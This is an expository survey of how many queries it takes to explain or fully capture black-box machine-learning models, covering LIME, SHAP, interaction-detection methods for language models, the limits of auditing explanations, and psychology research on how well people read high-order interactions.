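A lower bound for noise-free queries must be based on a source of uncertainty other than noise. In a similar setting, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, a 2026 paper on tracing a language model's output to parts of its context, draws the unknown quantities at random and bounds how much uncertainty remains after any sequence of queries, even if each query depends on the earlier answers. However, its queries can also run backwards through the model, so the result does not carry over directly to a black box.

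### The error floor

Karakaya and Ercetin also tested how interactions affect recovery when there are fewer queries than features. They gave *k* features a linear effect of +1 or −1 and the others no effect. In one set of trials they added random noise to the output, and in the other they added pairwise interactions, which they call curvature, but no noise.

As the noise shrank, the probability of naming the wrong features fell from near 1 to near 0. But when features interacted, the error rates of both ridge regression and Lasso levelled off above zero, even when the linear effects were clearly stronger than the interactions. Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that the queries supplied too little information.

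The example model *f* = x₁ + 3x₂x₃ suggests another cause. At the point (0.5, 1, 0.5), let *z* be 1 for a feature that keeps its value and 0 for a hidden one. Averaging *f* over the hidden features gives 0.5z₁ + 1.5z₂z₃. Only x₁ has a linear effect, so it is the only correct answer under the experiment's rule. But if each feature is hidden half the time, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which ranks x₂ and x₃ above x₁. Under the rule, this would be an error no matter how many queries were made.

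There are only eight ways to keep or hide three features, and the eight noise-free averages reveal the whole function, so no information is missing in this case. The error comes from using a linear fit to isolate one part of a nonlinear function. It is also debatable whether x₁ alone is the right answer, since x₂ and x₃ together change the output more.

### Finer regions on deterministic models

Hiding regions at random can make detailed explanations fail even when the model has no noise. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. LIME gives a region a score of 1 if it contains the whole shape, but if the shape is split over *p* regions, each gets a score of about 1/2^(*p*−1), even with unlimited queries.

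When a shape is split over ten regions, each region's score is about 1/512. A random query has a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing all ten regions. In 1,000 random queries, LIME's default number, there is a 38% chance that the detector never responds, which leaves every score at zero. This failure comes from how the analyst chose the queries. If the analyst instead starts from the complete image and hides one region at a time, the output drops to 0 for exactly those ten regions. This takes 61 queries for an image with 60 regions.

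Experiments on real networks show a similar contrast. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, divided images into about 49 regions and explained the predictions of three image classifiers. They scored each explanation by blanking out pixels from least to most influential, then in the opposite order, and comparing the network's average confidence in the two runs. A larger difference means the explanation ranked the pixels better.

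| Queries | Scores from | Difference in confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, hiding one region at a time | LIME's regression | 13.3 |
| 50, showing one region at a time | LIME's regression | 14.9 |
| 50, random | LIME's regression | 6.8 |
| 50, random | simple averages | 16.0 |
| 400, random | LIME's regression | 24.1 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, random | LIME's regression | 25.8 |

Fifty random queries would normally be enough to fit a linear model with 49 regions. But when the regression had as many unknowns as queries, the linear model's imperfect fit to these networks caused errors in the scores, and simple averages did much better. Going from 50 to 400 random queries helped a lot, but a further ten- or twentyfold increase added only 1.7 points.

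In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into categories such as invoices and forms. They treated each block of text as one region and divided the rest of the page with a grid, whose resolution they varied. They then measured how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of regions, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.875 when the rest of the page was a single region, 0.763 with a 10 by 10 grid and 0.615 with a 30 by 10 grid. More queries improved agreement, but explanations with more regions needed more queries to become stable.

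### What coarse regions hide

A coarse explanation gains precision by merging effects. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for a linear model, LIME's score for a region is the sum of its pixels' effects. If one half of a region raises the output by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, the region's score is 0, and more queries would only bring the estimate closer to 0.

Merging can also hide a fault in the model. Many of the scanned documents carry an identification code that reveals their category, and networks learn to classify by the code instead of the rest of the page. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With blocks of text as regions, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. They then explained those 15 again using regions from SLIC, a common algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. The region containing the code ranked in the top five for only five documents and averaged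 about 39th in the other ten.

Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-block ranking, so the comparison favours text blocks. It still shows that an analyst using SLIC could easily have missed the shortcut. SLIC's regions were too coarse around the code, where they mixed it with the background. The total number of regions was not the problem, since SLIC ranked the code as low as 71st and must have produced at least 71 regions.

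A method can use small regions without making too many queries by creating them only where they seem to matter. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) divides an image into quarters, computes their Shapley values from 16 queries and then divides the relevant quarters again. If a single pixel matters in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, seven rounds would find it with 112 queries, while testing every pixel separately would take more than 16,000. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses two queries per split and follows boundaries in the image instead of a fixed grid. But a search that divides only the relevant regions will miss a quarter whose parts have effects that cancel out.

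## How many queries would it take to capture the whole model?

Each explanation so far summarizes part of a model, such as one feature's average effect or one prediction. An analyst who can run many queries could instead sample the model densely enough to predict its output for any input. The number of queries this takes depends on the number of features and on what the analyst already knows about the model.

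### A grid over every input

Suppose a model has *d* features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a *d*-dimensional cube. Suppose also that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any one feature:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \max_i |x_i - y_i|$$

The analyst wants a copy of the model that is within 0.1 of the real output at every input.

Five values per feature are enough, because every number between 0 and 1 lies within 0.1 of one of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The analyst queries every combination of these values, which takes 5^*d* queries for *d* features. The analyst then uses the output at the nearest combination as the prediction for any other input.

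No smaller set of queries can achieve this. A query fixes the output to within 0.1 only inside a cube of side 0.2 around it, which has a volume of 0.2^*d*. Fewer than 5^*d* such cubes can't fill the whole space, so some input *x* is more than 0.1 away from every query. Let *g* be the function that gives each input's distance to the nearest query. Both *g* and −*g* obey the smoothness rule and equal 0 at every query. But at *x*, *g* is above 0.1 and −*g* is below −0.1, so any prediction for *x* is off by more than 0.1 for at least one of them. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call *g* a fooling function. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is 0 for both functions.

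| Features | Queries | Time at a million queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 3 years |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 30 million years |

Twenty features is not many, and the German credit data had that number. Halving the standard error for partial dependence took four times as many rows, but halving the error for the whole model takes 2^*d* times as many queries, or about a million times as many for 20 features.

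### Why averages are cheaper

A partial dependence curve doesn't need this many queries because each of its points is an average. With random sampling, the standard error of an average is σ/√*N* whether the model has three features or 3,000. The errors of individual rows largely cancel in the average, but a copy of the whole model has to be right at each input.

Krieg and Ullrich show that if the analyst fixes the queries in advance and wants a guarantee for every function that obeys the smoothness rule, estimating even the average output to within ε takes at least (1/8ε)^*d* queries. For an error of 0.01, that is 12.5^*d*. Choosing the queries at random avoids this exponential growth for averages, but leaves a small chance of a large error. A copy that has to be accurate everywhere still takes exponentially many queries, even if they are random.

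Smoother models do not solve the problem either. Suppose a model has *d* features, and its output and the output's derivatives of every order lie between −1 and 1. Krieg and Ullrich report a proof that with fewer than 2^(*d*/2) queries, no method can guarantee a smaller error than predicting 0 everywhere. For 100 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries, which would take about 36 years at a million a second.

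Each function in this proof is a weighted sum of interactions. To form the interactions, the features are grouped into pairs, and any selection of the pair sums x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on is multiplied together. There are 2^(*d*/2) possible selections, each with its own coefficient. If there are fewer queries than coefficients, some weighted sum of these products equals 0 at every queried point but not everywhere.

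The number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of features if the analyst knows only the direction of each feature's effect, for example that a bank's risk score never falls when a customer's debts rise. Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski (2010) prove this for such functions, called monotone, and for convex functions in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*.

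### Behaviour that random queries miss

The grid works only if the output can't change abruptly between nearby inputs. But a model can have a special rule for a few inputs, like the fraud model that treats a default salary of 60,000 as suspicious, and no grid is guaranteed to include them. An analyst who samples at random can at least calculate the chance of missing them.

If the rule affects a share *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* independent random queries all miss it is

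$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose 10,000 queries turn up nothing unusual. If *p*, the share of unusual cases, were 0.0003, the chance of this result would be 5%, and it would be smaller for any larger *p*. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 0.0003. In general, the limit after *n* such queries is about 3/*n*. A model that handles a million cases a day could pass this test and still go wrong in up to 300 of them.

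Rules that depend on many features at once can be much rarer. Suppose a rule applies only when *k* yes-or-no features have one particular combination of values, and every combination is equally likely. The rule then affects 1 in 2^*k* inputs, and it takes about 3 × 2^*k* queries to have a 95% chance of triggering it. That is about 3,000 queries for 10 features, 3 million for 20 and 3 billion for 30.

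This limit applies only to the population the analyst sampled. If no input is more than ten times as likely in a second population as in the first, the limit there is ten times as high, or 0.003. If the second population contains inputs that could not occur in the first, the clean result gives no limit. Someone who wants to trigger the rule can also deliberately choose an input that does so, however rare it is among ordinary inputs.

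The calculation also assumes that the analyst would recognize the behaviour when a query triggers it, but a refused loan looks much the same whether or not an odd rule caused it. An analyst who already suspects a particular rule can test for it directly. Two queries, one with a salary of 60,000 and one with 60,001, would expose the fraud model.

### Checking explanations from outside

People outside a company face a similar problem when they try to check its explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) imagine a company that screens job applicants with a model and gives each one a decision and an explanation. The company controls both, so it could make up explanations that look fair. An auditor collects the records, decisions and explanations of *n* randomly drawn applicants and checks whether they are consistent.

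In this set-up, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant's record and a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. For example, an explanation might be that the model rejects everyone with no degree and less than two years' experience. The explanation's local loss is the share of applicants in the region for whom the simple classifier gives a different decision from the model. The auditor picks a threshold γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss at or above it.

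To test an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region contains one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably include nobody from it except the applicant who received the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality, λ, as the probability that a random applicant falls in the smallest region covered by any of the explanations. A small λ means very local explanations.

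Their main theorem holds for any auditing method. For each method, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances, ε₁ (the permitted relative error in the threshold) and ε₂ (the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations). When the tolerances are small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of applicants the auditor needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, γ below 1/3 and λ below ε₂². It also excludes some distributions that put a lot of weight on single values.

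The proof uses models constructed so that a few applicants from a region give no information about whether that region's explanation is accurate. For these models, an auditor with only one or two applicants per region learns nothing about accuracy by combining them across many regions. The theorem is therefore a worst-case result, and auditing an ordinary model may take fewer applicants.

A second theorem shows that auditing works if the regions are large enough. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the following number of applicants is enough for any model and any explanations with locality λ:

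$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

The method splits the applicants into two groups and uses the second to check the explanations given to the first. The number of queries again grows as 1/λ, so it depends largely on the size of the regions.

With many features, the regions tend to be tiny. A box that covers half of each feature's range contains an eighth of all inputs if there are three evenly spread features, but fewer than one in a million if there are 20. The regions can be even smaller if the model's decision boundary is curved. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. With *d* features, a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data.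 For 30 features, that is one input in 69 trillion. For regions this small and tolerances of 0.01, the minimum is more than two billion applicants, based on the constants in the proof of the main theorem.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of image classifiers to be just as local, since a reader can infer little about other photographs from a map of the important pixels in one. They argue this from published examples and do not measure λ.

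The theorem depends heavily on the auditor's limited access. An auditor who could query the model freely could generate 400 inputs inside a region and estimate the local loss to within about five percentage points, regardless of the number of features. The main difficulty would be generating realistic inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly conclude that an effective auditor needs more access to the model than a group of applicants has.

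The theorem also doesn't cover SHAP, because Shapley values don't include a region or a simple classifier to check. An explanation that passes such an audit could still mislead in other ways.

### What structure saves

The number of queries is exponential because the analyst has to allow for every function that obeys a general rule such as smoothness. Real models may be much simpler than the most complex of these functions, and an analyst who knows how they are simpler can need far fewer queries.

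Suppose an analyst knows only that the output of the example model *f* = x₁ + 3x₂x₃ can change by up to seven times the largest change in any feature. The analyst would need a grid of 70³ = 343,000 queries to copy the model to within 0.1. If the analyst also knows that the output is linear in each feature when the other two stay fixed, eight queries, one at each corner of the domain, determine the output everywhere.

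A model takes fewer queries to capture if only a few of its features matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 features but its output depends on only five. Once the analyst knows which five, a grid with five values per feature takes 5⁵ = 3,125 queries. To find them, the analyst starts with two inputs that give different outputs and copies half of the differing features from the second input into the first. The new output shows which half contains a feature that matters. Repeated halving finds one such feature in about ten queries. But the search needs two inputs with different outputs to start, so it can miss a feature that matters only in rare cases.

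A model may also depend on a few combinations of features, such as total debt when the debt is split across 50 accounts. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral, 2010) shows how to approximate a model that depends on *k* unknown weighted sums of the features. Under certain smoothness and variation conditions, the method approximates the model everywhere with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with *d*. For models with a yes-or-no output, *Is your function low-dimensional?* (2018) gives a method for finding candidate relevant directions with (*sk*/ε)^O(*k*) queries, where *s* measures how long and winding the decision boundary is. This bound does not depend on *d*, but *k* is in the exponent, so the advantage disappears if many directions matter.

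A model that depends on every feature can also be captured with far fewer queries than it has possible inputs, provided it has no high-order interactions. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. If no interaction involves more than two features, the model has only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 unknown coefficients, and 211 well-chosen queries determine all of them. The number of coefficients still grows quickly as interactions involve more features. With 100 features and interactions of up to five features, there are about 79 million coefficients.

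If the analyst accepts a small average error instead of an exact copy, far fewer queries can be enough. *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) describes the Low-Degree Algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan as one of the first rigorous results for this approach. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) shows that for yes-or-no features, bounded outputs and a fixed maximum order, the number of random queries needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of features.

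It also shows why the logarithm is unavoidable, even for a model that returns one of its features. In *N* random queries, two features have the same values every time with probability 1/2^*N*. If that happens, the analyst can't tell which of the two the model returns. With 1,000 features and ten queries, the chance is about one in 1,000 for each of almost 500,000 pairs, so on average almost 500 pairs will match.

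The third kind of structure is sparsity, which means that few of the possible interactions are actually present. An analyst can then test many pairs at once. Split the features into two groups, and let *a* and *b* be values for the first and second group. Four queries give

$$f(a, b) - f(a, 0) - f(0, b) + f(0, 0)$$

All the main effects cancel, and so do interactions within either group, leaving only interactions between the groups. In the example model, if x₁ and x₂ are in one group, x₃ is in the other, and all three features are set to 1, the test gives 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 3, which is the interaction. With 1,000 features split in half, one test covers 250,000 pairs.

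A single test can miss interactions that cancel each other out, so Tyagi and Vybiral (2018), in *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions*, repeat it with different groups and random changes of sign. If $|S_i|$ is the number of interactions of order *i* that are present, their method finds all of them with high probability from a number of queries proportional to

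$$c_1|S_1|\log\frac{d}{|S_1|} \;+\; c_2|S_2|\log\frac{d^2}{|S_2|}\log d \;+\; \sum_{i \ge 3} c_i^{\,i}\, i^2\, |S_i|^2 \log^2 d$$

The first term covers the main effects and the second covers pairs. The number of features appears only inside logarithms, but the factor $c_i^{\,i}$ grows very quickly with the order. Every interaction must also reach a known minimum size somewhere. Finally, no feature can belong to interactions of two different orders once the analyst merges main effects into the pairs that contain them.

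A method that needs few queries can still be impractical. Krieg and Ullrich describe a method whose number of queries grows only polynomially with *d*, but whose computation involves at least 2^*d* coefficients.

### Interactions in language models

Whether real models have such structure is an empirical question, and language models are a hard test because the meaning of a word depends so much on other words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, but the positive effect comes from the two words together.

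SPEX explains a language model's output for one text. Each query hides some of the words or sentences and records the output, such as the score for a positive review. The method codes every word as 1 or −1, depending on whether it is hidden, and writes the output as a sum of products, with one coefficient for each set of words. If the three features of the example model can only be 1 or −1, its formula already has this form. The coefficient is 1 for x₁, 3 for the pair x₂ and x₃, and 0 for the other six sets. SPEX relies on nearly all coefficients being close to zero, and finds the large ones in three steps:

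1. It makes 256 queries in a pattern that yields 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many sets. Since few coefficients are large, many of the totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the queries with certain words flipped from hidden to visible or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped words include an odd number of words from its set. In the example model, flipping x₂ turns the 3 into −3 but leaves the 1 unchanged, so the 3 must belong to a set that contains x₂. An error-correcting code determines which words to flip, so that the sign changes identify the whole set even if a few of them are wrong.
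3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which leaves more totals with only one large coefficient, and searches again.

With three such patterns and interactions of up to about five words, this takes roughly 20,000 queries for a 100-word text. The number grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a 1,000-word text takes only about 50% more queries.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. They measured how well its surrogate predicted the model's output for 10,000 random ways of hiding words or sentences. For long texts, the surrogate was up to 20% more faithful than methods that ignore interactions. In one passage of 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three sentences as necessary for the answer, and SPEX identified those three as the strongest three-way interaction. Kang and colleagues note that SPEX can fail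 if the interactions are not sparse.

Explaining one output with twenty thousand runs of a large model still takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also using the fact that important interactions tend to come with important smaller ones, a pattern they call hierarchical. For 20 inputs from each of two tasks, they took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had some of the largest coefficients.

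Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and reads the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set. In tests on four datasets, Butler and colleagues used between two and eight times *n* log₂ *n* queries, where *n* is the number of features. For 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries. The results were around 15% to 25% more faithful than those from a linear surrogate.

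The example model is not hierarchical, because the pair x₂ and x₃ has a large coefficient but neither feature has one by itself. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and splitting on x₂ or x₃ alone does not improve its predictions. With many features, the tree may never split on one and then the other. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that boosted trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

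Other evidence also points to sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in four language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 20 inputs for each. A few interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero. But these models have at most seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest language model for which Butler and colleagues reported results has eight billion. The findings may not hold for the much larger models in use in 2026.

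*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improved on ProxySPEX with a faster and more exact way of reading interactions from trees. Its method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors across 54 datasets, often by orders of magnitude, and works with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models it explained were made of trees, which could have favoured it, but it kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

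The interactions in the trees still don't exactly match the model's. ProxySHAP can correct for the difference by sampling it, as RegressionMSR does for Shapley values, but the correction is noisy. For interactions of order *k*, its variance can grow in proportion to *n*^(*k*−1) divided by the number of queries. With 100 features, the analyst would need far more than 100 queries to correct pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for interactions of order five. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. For high-order interactions in long texts, the analyst has to trust that the trees have learned the right ones.

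All these methods capture much less than a whole model. They describe how hiding parts of one text changes the output, so each new text requires a new set of queries. They also measure fidelity as an average over random ways of hiding words. A surrogate that makes accurate predictions on each of 10,000 fresh queries could still be badly wrong for up to about 0.03% of inputs.

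## How much of a model's behaviour can a person take in?

ProxySPEX can describe a language model's response to a single text with about 200 coefficients. A person still has to read them, and many apply to groups of words rather than single words. Psychologists were studying how well people handle this kind of information long before SHAP and LIME existed.

### Differences between differences

*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues, tested 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with statistical graphs. Each problem showed a bar chart of made-up data on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people like. Participants had to complete a description so that it matched the chart.

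Every chart contained an interaction among variables with two possible values each. In this invented example, people have rated eight kinds of cake out of ten:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced, chocolate | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Iced, carrot | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Plain, chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain, carrot | 9 | 1 | 8 |

From chocolate to carrot, the preference for fresh cakes rises by 3 points if the cakes are iced and by 7 if they are plain. The rise is 4 points larger for plain cakes, and this 4 is the three-way interaction. A fourth variable, such as whether the cakes are rich or low in fat, would require a second table and a comparison of the two results. In general, the interaction among *k* two-valued variables is

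$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^k} (-1)^{k-|x|} f(x)$$

where |*x*| is the number of variables set to 1. The sum has 2^*k* terms, and all of them count equally. In the cake example, changing any one rating by more than 4 points in the right direction would reverse the sign of the answer. A reader who looks at only some of the bars therefore can't be sure of the answer, which is why Halford and colleagues chose this task.

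Charts with more variables also have more bars, and the extra bars alone could make them harder. To rule this out, the experiment compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions, which together take the same eight bars and about as many words. It compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions in the same way.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. Confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

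In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave a version of the cake task to 86 students who knew little about interactions. The students saw worked examples and practised before each set of problems. Each problem had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Problem | Bars | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
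| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 65 seconds |

When the number of bars was held constant, adding a variable to the interaction lowered accuracy by 8 points in the first comparison and 12 in the second. But the students were still far above chance with four variables, so performance declines gradually up to that point. Du and Sun did not test five variables, and the evidence for a collapse at five comes from Halford and colleagues' experiment with 30 people.

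Half of the students had warmed up by completing analogies between unlike things, such as a furnace burning coal and a stomach digesting food, while the others had only judged finished analogies. Those who had completed analogies took 60 seconds on a four-way problem, compared with 70 for the others, but they did not get significantly more answers right.

### Reading a surface

Even an interaction between two features can be hard to read if the features vary continuously, as most features in a model do. Hood, Graber and Brase (2020), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, showed 48 graphs to 128 psychology undergraduates after a short tutorial. Each graph plotted an outcome against two features. The students had to say whether it showed main effects, an interaction, both or neither, so chance accuracy was again 25%.

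There were four kinds of graph. One was a contour plot, which puts the two features on the axes and shows the outcome by colour, like a partial dependence surface. The others were a flat scatterplot with colour for one of the features, a fixed three-dimensional scatterplot and one that the student could rotate. The coefficients that Hood and colleagues report imply these success rates for a typical student:

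| Graph | Main effects only | Interaction only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contour plot | 54% | 27% | 27% | 68% |
| Flat scatterplot with colour | 59% | 31% | 33% | 63% |
| Fixed 3D scatterplot | 33% | 35% | 27% | 68% |
| Rotatable 3D scatterplot | 51% | 26% | 31% | 65% |

The students did little better than chance whenever a graph contained an interaction. Being able to rotate the scatterplot helped them see main effects but not interactions. These rates are somewhat inflated because Hood and colleagues had excluded 11 students who scored at or below chance.

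A novice who looks at the partial dependence surface for x₂ and x₃ in the example model may not notice that the two features interact.

Training can make interactions easier to read from a graph. In earlier experiments by the psychologists David Peebles and Nadia Ali, novices were much worse at reading interactions between two variables, each with two values, from line graphs than from bar graphs, and often ignored the variable on the horizontal axis. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, Peebles and Ali (2015) then tested academics who regularly worked with such data, who did equally well with both. Peebles and Ali note that experts learn to recognize a few common patterns, such as crossing lines for an interaction and parallel lines for none. An analyst who has seen many ICE plots can probably recognize a fan of lines in the same way.

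### Four chunks of what?

Experts can take in a whole pattern at once because human memory works with chunks rather than individual facts. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as a unit. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarized evidence that people can hold about seven chunks in short-term memory. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later data and put the limit at about four, with most estimates between three and five.

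The lower figure applies when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan that prevented silent rehearsal. Participants recalled about three chunks whether each was a single word or a well-learned pair, so they remembered twice as many words with pairs. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit. The dispute makes little difference to someone facing 200 coefficients, because even a limit of seven is far too low to take them all in.

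Larger chunks make a greater difference. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices, but both groups remember random arrangements of pieces about equally badly. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* concludes that masters hold no more chunks than novices, but that each chunk covers several pieces in a familiar pattern. Chunks may not be the whole explanation. *Functional cerebral reorganization* cites experiments in which a distracting task that should have wiped out the contents of working memory had almost no effect on experts. According to two theories from the 1990s, this is because experts quickly store new information in long-term memory, using structures built through years of practice.

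Chunking can also reduce the order of an interaction. Body mass index (BMI) is weight divided by the square of height, so a model given weight and height separately may contain an interaction between them. If its risk score depends on them only through BMI, a single curve for BMI describes the effect completely. A doctor who is used to BMI then needs to think about one variable instead of two.

Combining several quantities into one hides the individual quantities. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver can read it from a dial as a single number, but that number doesn't show how velocity would change if the same journey took longer. Similarly, a curve for BMI doesn't by itself show how much weight a tall patient would have to lose to reduce the risk score by five points, so the doctor has to go back to the BMI formula to work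 it out.

A black box can also contain interactions that match no existing concept. If a credit model combines age, postcode, loan length and time of day in some arbitrary way, the analyst is like a chess master looking at randomly placed pieces, with no familiar patterns to recognise. Naming the combination would help only after the analyst had learned how it behaves.

### One step at a time

Working memory limits what people can consider at once, but they can split a problem into steps and write down the intermediate results. Finding the three-way interaction in the cake table takes four subtractions to get the preferences, two to compare them and one more to get 4. A four-way interaction takes 15 subtractions and a five-way interaction takes 31. A child could do these with a pencil, although the academics in the 2005 experiment did no better than guessing on a five-way problem.

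The child can get the right number with a pencil but may still be unable to say what a five-way interaction of 4 means for a particular cake. Halford and colleagues' experiment concerns this kind of understanding, which requires a person to relate all the variables to one another at once.

In the University of Queensland announcement, Halford concludes from the result that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world. The experiment does not show this. Mathematicians prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by using notation and working one step at a time.

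His practical warning is better supported. Workers who have too many variables to consider may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, particularly under time pressure. A reader of an explanation can easily do the same, for example by remembering that a feature raises the risk but forgetting the two conditions under which the feature lowers it.

How hard a whole model is to understand depends on how many interactions matter and how many features each one involves, not on the number of features alone. An additive model with 50 features has no interactions, so a person can study its 50 curves one at a time and add up the heights on paper. A limit of about four variables therefore doesn't by itself show that nobody can understand a whole model.

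Time is also a limit. At the students' pace of 65 seconds each, reading all 4,845 possible four-way interactions among 20 features would take about 87 hours, or roughly two working weeks. With 100 features there are 3.9 million, which would take about 35 working years. At the students' error rate, more than a quarter of the answers would still be wrong.

In many models, most of these interactions are close to zero, and nobody would need to read those. The experiments on memory and graphs show that people have trouble with high-order interactions. But whether a person can take in a given model also depends on the model, so these experiments can't settle that question.

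### Experiments with model explanations

A more direct test is to give people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of such experiments with 3,800 participants. The models predicted New York apartment prices from either two features or eight, and were linear, so they had no interactions. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

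People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing how a model worked did not make people more likely to follow its good advice, and it made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the reason. A linear model with eight features is small by the standards of machine learning, but each prediction still requires eight multiplications.

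The kind of complexity matters as well as the amount. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues asked people to work with sets of if-then rules. They varied the length of the rules, the number of repeated terms and the number of new concepts (intermediate terms defined by other rules). New concepts slowed people down more than greater length or repetition did. This limits the case for chunking, because readers must first learn any chunk that is new to them.

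In a 2020 paper, Ashraf Abdul and colleagues used chunks to design explanations, with a method called COGAM. They counted the visual chunks in a chart of a model's effects, checked the count against people's reading times, and then replaced some of the curves with straight lines. They found that this could reduce the reader's mental load without making the model less accurate.

Other evidence suggests that explanations can be too simple. In a small 2013 study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Todd Kulesza and colleagues explained a music recommender to its users. They varied the explanation's completeness (how much of the system it covered) and its soundness (how accurately it described those parts). More complete explanations helped participants understand the recommender better, and participants considered them more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, participants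 found the explanations more mentally demanding and trusted them less.

These results are compatible if extra detail helps when it answers a question the reader already has. Someone who wonders why a song appeared in a playlist has to guess if a short explanation omits the reason. Someone pricing apartments may need only the model's prediction, in which case eight coefficients are mainly a distraction.

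Recent experiments have used explanations that language models write themselves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. For example, volunteers might see its answer to "Do all birds fly?" and predict its answer to "Do some birds fly?" They made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

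| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions on the test's 700 related questions. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance.

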